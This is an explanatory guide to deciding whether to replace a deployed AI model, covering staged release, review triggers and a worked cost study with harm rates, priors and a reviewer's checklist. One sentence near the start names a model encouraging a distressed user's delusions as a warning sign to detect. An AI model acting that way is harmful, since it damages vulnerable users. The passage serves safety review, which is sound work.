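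A small release is better for detecting frequent warning signs, such as conversations in which the model encourages a distressed user's delusions, than for detecting serious harm, which is much rarer. If the developer counts only serious events, it may miss a dangerous model. A model that causes 30 serious events per 100 million, ten times the defender's rate, would have about a 60% chance of causing none in a month with 10% of users.

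Leaving vulnerable users out of the release protects them during the trial, but the developer then learns nothing about how the challenger affects them before they start using it. A reasonable compromise is to begin with adults who have agreed to take part, add groups under closer supervision later, and keep the defender available for anyone not yet covered.

The developer should run offline tests first and a limited release last, so that it can reject a bad challenger before exposing anyone to it. It can then raise the challenger's share in steps, for instance from 1% of users to 5% and then 25%, pausing at each step long enough for reports to arrive.

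### Writing review dates and triggers in advance

A developer should write its rules before the evidence arrives, when it has less reason to explain away a bad result. Katz's article suggests first defining the change to look for, choosing two or three signals, and writing down the costs of acting and of waiting. The next steps are to derive the threshold from those costs and check the rule against past disruptions and quiet periods. The article also recommends doubling and halving the costs to see whether the decision changes.

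For a model, each trigger also needs an action, a deadline and a named person with the authority to act. A plan for the challenger's release might include these:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| One serious event | Stop adding users, and investigate within two days |
| Two serious events in the next 10 million conversations | Return everyone to the defender the same day |
| Monitors catch fewer than 30 of 100 planted harmful transcripts | Stop adding users until the monitors improve |
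| Two expert testers independently object | Hold the release, even if the measured results are good |
| 20, 40 and 80 million conversations in total, or three months since the last review | Switch, discard or continue |

The developer can calculate how often a trigger would give a false alarm. A challenger as safe as the defender would have about a 3% chance of causing at least two serious events in 10 million conversations. A challenger that causes 30 per 100 million would have an 80% chance. Returning everyone to the defender after a single event would catch 95% of challengers that dangerous, but would also reject 24% of those as safe as the defender. This stricter trigger is better when switching back is easy and another event would be very harmful.

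Frequent reviews give a bad challenger more chances to pass by luck. Digalakis and colleagues allow for this by widening the margin of error according to the number of reviews. If the developer could approve the challenger at any of three reviews and split the 5% chance of error equally among them, the challenger would need 78 million event-free conversations instead of 57 million. If the first two reviews could only lead to rejection, 57 million would still be enough.

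The defender needs review triggers too, since it stays in service in the meantime. A rise in its harm rate, a change in its mix of users or the arrival of a better challenger should each prompt a review. The developer should schedule these reviews early enough to give customers the notice it has promised.

Finally, the plan should state what happens if nobody holds a review. A sensible default is that the challenger gets no additional users and the defender's restrictions stay in place. A "continue" decision should also expire on a fixed date, with a named person responsible for renewing it. Otherwise, a temporary delay can keep the old model in use without anyone having decided to keep it.

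## A complete worked study and how to check one

In this invented example, a developer runs a service that handles 50 million conversations a quarter and has to decide whether to keep its model for another year or replace it. The safety records are the ones used earlier: five serious events in 200 million conversations for the defender, and none in 10 million for the challenger. The defender's mean harm rate is 2.75 per 100 million conversations, and the challenger's is 5. A serious event costs $2 million on average, counting everyone's losses.

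Each quarter, the defender costs $6 million for computing capacity and $1 million for upkeep. The challenger needs half as much of each, but switching to it has a one-time cost of $4 million.

### Four quarters of costs

At its mean rate, the defender would cause 0.5 × 2.75 = 1.375 serious events a quarter, which would cost $2.75 million. The challenger would cause 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 events, which would cost $5 million. All figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

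| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep:** capacity | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 24.00 |
| Upkeep | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Expected harm | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 11.00 |
| Total | 9.75 | 9.75 | 9.75 | 9.75 | 39.00 |
| **Replace:** switching | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Capacity | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 12.00 |
| Upkeep | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
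| Expected harm | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 20.00 |
| Total | 12.50 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 38.00 |

Replacing is cheaper by $1 million. It saves $14 million in running costs, but adds $9 million of expected harm and $4 million of switching costs.

Replacing also takes almost the whole year to pay off. After nine months it has cost $29.5 million, against $29.25 million for keeping the defender. If the developer expects to move everyone to a much better model at that point, it should skip this challenger.

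The totals are not discounted, but discounting makes little difference over a year. Suppose the developer pays for switching at the start and the other costs come due at the end of each quarter. At 10% interest a year, keeping the model costs $36.8 million and replacing it costs $36.0 million. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) uses 3.5% for most costs and 1.5% for effects on life and health, and at those rates replacing the model is cheaper by $0.8 million. Keeping it would be cheaper only if interest exceeded about 44% a year.

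### Why upper bounds reverse the answer

A cautious analyst might use the 95% upper bounds instead of the means. The defender's bound of 5.3 per 100 million implies 10.5 events a year and $21 million of harm. The challenger's bound of 30 implies 60 events and $120 million.

| Harm rate used | Keep | Replace | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $38.4 million | $27.2 million | Replace, by $11.2 million |
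| Mean | $39.0 million | $38.0 million | Replace, by $1.0 million |
| 95% upper bound | $49.0 million | $137.8 million | Keep, by $88.8 million |

The reversal happens because the developer knows much less about the challenger than about the defender. The $138 million is not the challenger's expected cost. Under the half-event prior used for the mean rates, the challenger's true rate has only about a 1.4% chance of being as high as 30.

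The bounds also exaggerate the two risks by different amounts. The defender's bound is about twice its mean, and the challenger's is six times. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe almost the same situation in *The Perils of Prudence*, which criticizes how US agencies assessed cancer risks in the 1980s. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but an agency overestimates A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and the agency will restrict the wrong one.

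In another of their examples, a person has to choose between two chemicals. One carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer for each year of exposure. The other is probably harmless, but has a 5% chance of carrying a 1 in 1,000 risk. The second chemical's overall risk is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half that of the first, but most people's instinct is to avoid it. Risk aversion is no reason to choose the more dangerous chemical, because the person either gets cancer or doesn't.

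The medians in the table are misleading in the opposite direction. Nichols and Zeckhauser also recommend the mean for most health risks.

Using high estimates for several inputs makes the exaggeration worse. If the analyst doubled the exposure, the harm rate and the cost per event "to be safe", the estimated harm would be eight times as high. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) cites work on the US Environmental Protection Agency in which multiplying several 95th-percentile inputs gave an estimate beyond the 99th percentile of the actual risk.

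According to a report from National Academies Press, mean estimates minimize the social cost of errors, but upper bounds lead to lower health risks, though also to too much spending on risk control. That is a reasonable defence of upper bounds when a regulator is deciding how strictly to control a single pollutant. It is much less convincing for a replacement study, because rejecting one model means using the other, which also causes harm.

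Some people would still pay extra to avoid a small chance of dozens of serious events. The study can include that preference by adding a further cost to a very bad year. Raising the harm rate instead would hide a value judgement in a statistical estimate.

### Adding a review after the first quarter

So far the developer has only two plans, and both last all year. Suppose it can replace the defender now, count the serious events during the first quarter, and then either continue with the challenger or return to the defender. Returning costs another $4 million.

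The calculation needs the chance of each possible event count. The challenger's record contains 10 million conversations, and the first quarter adds 50 million. Under the half-event prior, the chance of no events in the quarter is

√(10 ÷ 60) = 40.8%

The chance of k events comes from the chance of k − 1 events:

chance of k = chance of (k − 1) × (k − ½)/k × 50/60

For one event, that is 40.8% × ½ × 5/6 = 17.0%.

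After k events in the quarter, the challenger's mean rate becomes (k + ½) events per 60 million conversations. The next three quarters would add 150 million conversations, so the expected number of further events is 2.5 × (k + ½). At $2 million per event, plus $10.5 million in running costs, continuing would cost $(13 + 5k) million. Returning would cost $(4 + 3 × 9.75) million = $33.25 million, regardless of k.

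| Events in first quarter | Chance | Cost of continuing for three quarters | Cost of returning | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.8% | $13 million | $33.25 million | Continue |
| 1 | 17.0% | $18 million | $33.25 million | Continue |
| 2 | 10.6% | $23 million | $33.25 million | Continue |
| 3 | 7.4% | $28 million | $33.25 million | Continue |
| 4 | 5.4% | $33 million | $33.25 million | Continue, barely |
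| 5 or more | 18.8% | $38 million or more | $33.25 million | Return |

The last three quarters have an expected cost of $20.9 million, calculated by multiplying each chance by the cost of the cheaper choice and adding the results. The first quarter costs $12.5 million, so the whole plan has an expected cost of $33.4 million. That is $4.6 million less than replacing without a review and $5.6 million less than keeping the defender.

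The review is valuable because the challenger is so uncertain. Viscusi and Zeckhauser show the same effect with a patient who needs treatment in two periods. An established treatment works half the time. A new one has an unknown success rate, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so it also works half the time on average. A patient who uses the established treatment twice can expect one healthy period, while one who starts with the new treatment and switches only if it fails can expect 1.08.

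The developer's review is worth less if events take a long time to come to light. If only 25% of the first quarter's events are known by the review, and the developer allows for this, the plan costs $34.5 million. If the developer wrongly assumes that it has seen them all, the cost rises to $36.8 million, because it keeps a dangerous challenger too often.

### Who pays for the information

The developer learns about the challenger partly by letting it harm people. In the first quarter, the challenger would cause 2.5 serious events on average, compared with 1.375 for the defender. If the developer returns to the defender, it will do so after about nine serious events on average.

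Under the cheapest review plan, 6.3 events are expected over the year, against 5.5 for keeping the defender. The plan saves money mainly through lower running costs. It also makes people slightly less safe, although a stricter rule for returning changes that.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected serious events |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the defender | $39.0 million | 5.5 |
| Replace, return after one or more events | $37.5 million | 5.5 |
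| Replace, return after two or more | $34.9 million | 5.4 |
| Replace, return after three or more | $33.8 million | 5.6 |
| Replace, return after five or more | $33.4 million | 6.3 |
| Replace with no review | $38.0 million | 10.0 |

Returning after two events costs $1.5 million more than the cheapest plan and prevents almost one serious event. The developer already values an event at $2 million, so by those figures the two-event rule isn't quite worth it. But it is much easier to defend to the public, because it is cheaper and very slightly safer than keeping the defender. I expect most people affected by the decision would prefer it.

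Even this rule can still be unfair to early users. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that regulators should be more willing to try uncertain drugs because later patients benefit from what doctors learn. They add that, to be ethical, a trial must also benefit early users in expectation. The challenger's early users face a higher expected risk than they would with the defender, while the developer keeps the savings. Unless the challenger also gives these users better answers or lower prices, the plan doesn't meet that requirement.

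A smaller release would expose fewer of them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes *confidence bootstrapping*, a method for self-driving cars that limits early deployment and expands it as safe operation makes cautious predictions more favourable.

Suppose the developer gives the challenger a fifth of the traffic in the first quarter, or 10 million conversations, and replaces the defender only if there are no events. The developer still pays the defender's full running costs that quarter, plus a fifth of the challenger's. If switching costs are proportional to the traffic moved, this plan costs $35.5 million and leads to about 5.5 events over the year. That is $2.1 million more than the cheapest review plan, but the plan adds only about 0.2 expected events to the defender's total in the first quarter, instead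 of 1.1.

### Retiring the model without a replacement

We have assumed so far that the service is worth providing. To test this, the developer needs to know how much more it is worth to everyone than whatever users would do without it. Suppose the difference is $15 million a quarter.

The defender is worth $8 million a quarter after $7 million of running costs, before subtracting harm. Retiring it without a replacement is therefore better than keeping it only if it causes more than $8 million of harm a quarter, which is equivalent to more than four serious events, or 8 per 100 million conversations. The defender's mean rate is 2.75 per 100 million, and the chance that its true rate is above 8 is less than 1 in 1,000.

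The result depends on what happens to the users. If closing the service forced customers to spend $4 million rewriting their software, the threshold for a one-year decision would rise to 9 per 100 million. It would also rise if people moved to another chatbot that harmed some of them.

The challenger has a higher threshold because it is cheaper to run. Over the year, including the cost of switching, it is better than no service if its rate is below 10.5 per 100 million, and there is about a 15% chance that its rate is above that. If the developer couldn't return to the defender, it would need to keep retirement as an option at the review.

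### Where the choice changes

A switching value is the value of an input at which the decision changes. Setting the costs of the two options equal and solving for that input gives the switching value. If each event costs v million dollars, keeping the model costs 28 + 5.5v million dollars and replacing it costs 18 + 10v million. These are equal when v = 10 ÷ 4.5, or about 2.22, so the switching value is about $2.22 million per event.

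The same method gives the other values below for replacing without a review. Each row changes one input and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Value in the study | Value at which the options tie | Keeping is cheaper if the input is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per serious event | $2 million | $2.22 million | Higher |
| Conversations a quarter, with fixed running costs | 50 million | 55.6 million | Higher |
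| Switching cost | $4 million | $5 million | Higher |
| Challenger's mean rate per 100 million | 5 | 5.25 | Higher |
| Defender's mean rate per 100 million | 2.75 | 2.5 | Lower |
| Quarters the challenger will be used | 4 | 3.2 | Lower |

These margins are narrow. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes an imaginary public project that needs an initial investment of £2 million and remains worthwhile until that figure reaches £2.58 million, an overrun of 29%. In this study, an 11% increase in the cost per event would reverse the choice, and nobody knows that cost to within 11%. A developer shouldn't replace the defender for a $1 million advantage without a review.

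The result in the conversations row depends on an assumption about how running costs change with use. If they stay fixed, more conversations favour keeping the defender, because replacing it then adds more harm but saves no more money. If they grow in proportion to use, replacing the defender is better at any volume above 40 million conversations a quarter, because the savings grow faster than the extra harm. An analyst who changes the number of conversations therefore has to decide which other costs change with it.

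The review plan is much less sensitive to these inputs. Replacing with a review is cheaper than keeping at any cost per event, because returning to the old model after two events gives both lower running costs and fewer expected events. Keeping would become cheaper only if switching cost more than about $8.7 million in each direction.

The ranking is less robust than it looks, because all these calculations use the half-event prior. Adding a whole event to each record instead is also defensible, and it changes the ranking.

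| Plan | Half an event added | Whole event added |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the defender | $39.0 million | $40.0 million |
| Replace with no review | $38.0 million | $58.0 million |
| Replace, then make the cheaper choice at the review | $33.4 million | $45.2 million |
| Give the challenger a fifth of traffic, then choose | $35.5 million | $42.7 million |

Keeping the defender is the cheapest of the four plans under the whole-event prior. The limited release is never the best plan in the table, but it loses less than full replacement if the more pessimistic prior is right.

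A different method supports the opposite choice. If a developer is 90% sure the challenger is no worse than the defender, the conservative calculation described earlier puts the challenger's expected rate at no more than about 3.2 per 100 million. Replacing would then cost at most $30.8 million, even without a review. Littlewood and colleagues suggest using their method to judge how optimistic another model is, by finding the confidence their method would need to give the same answer. Here the choice depends on whether the developer can justify being 90% sure.

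With these records, the limited release seems the better choice, provided the challenger passes its offline tests. Another 10 million clean conversations would make the prior matter less, but the developer can't settle the argument about priors with more arithmetic.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer should be able to rebuild every total from the inputs. It helps if the study uses the same rows for every option, because an empty cell must then be either a real zero or a mistake. *Analyze alternatives*, from the US Government Accountability Office, recommends using the same rows when comparing government programmes.

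| Error | Visible sign | Effect in the worked study |
|---|---|---|
| A missing option | Only "keep" and "replace" appear, with no dates, safeguards, reviews or retirement | The developer pays $38.0 million and misses a plan that costs $33.4 million |
| Sunk training cost | The challenger's column includes money spent before the decision | Adding $50 million for finished training raises replacement to $88 million |
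| Double-counted capacity | The same processors appear as a cost of keeping and a saving from replacing | Replacement seems to cost $14 million |
| Unequal treatment of the two records | The models have different statistics, definitions of harm or reporting delays | Using the challenger's raw rate of zero cuts replacement to $18 million |
| A borrowed machine life | The service life comes from an equipment or accounting schedule | Spreading the switching cost over five years cuts replacement to $34.8 million |
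| Harm to outsiders left out | The harm figure matches the legal budget | If the developer counts a twelfth of the harm, replacement wins by $9.2 million instead of $1 million |

Missing options are the hardest of these to notice, because the arithmetic can be correct without them. HM Treasury recommends a shortlist of about five options and warns against setting the cost of current arrangements to zero. A filter that cost $0.5 million a quarter and halved the defender's harm would reduce the cost of keeping the defender to $35.5 million, which is less than the cost of replacing it without a review. Future models add more options. Maddah points out that one challenger now and another next year produce four plans: keep the defender throughout, replace it with next year's challenger, buy today's challenger and keep it, or buy both in turn.

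To check for double counting, the reviewer can remove the $24 million of capacity from the cost of keeping the model and subtract it from the cost of replacement instead. The totals become $15 million for keeping and $14 million for replacing, and the difference should still be $1 million.

Unequal treatment can be hard to notice even when both columns use mean rates. If the analyst applied the prior only to the challenger, the defender's raw rate of 2.5 and the challenger's adjusted rate of 5 would make the two options tie at $38 million. A record from different users should also get less weight. In a self-driving example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios in an old setting could replace only about 120 in a new one, even though difficult conditions were rarer in the new setting.

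To check the service life, a reviewer should ask how long the developer's recent models lasted. Spreading the $4 million switching cost over the 16-month median life puts $3 million in the first year, so replacement costs $37 million. The five-year life puts only $0.8 million there, and it is wrong unless the developer expects to keep the challenger that long.

The easiest way to check whether the study leaves out harm to outsiders is to ask where the $2 million per event came from. If it came from the company's lawyers or insurers, it probably measures only what the company expects to pay. The reviewer should then ask for a second total that includes the losses of the people harmed, and check whether the recommendation changes.
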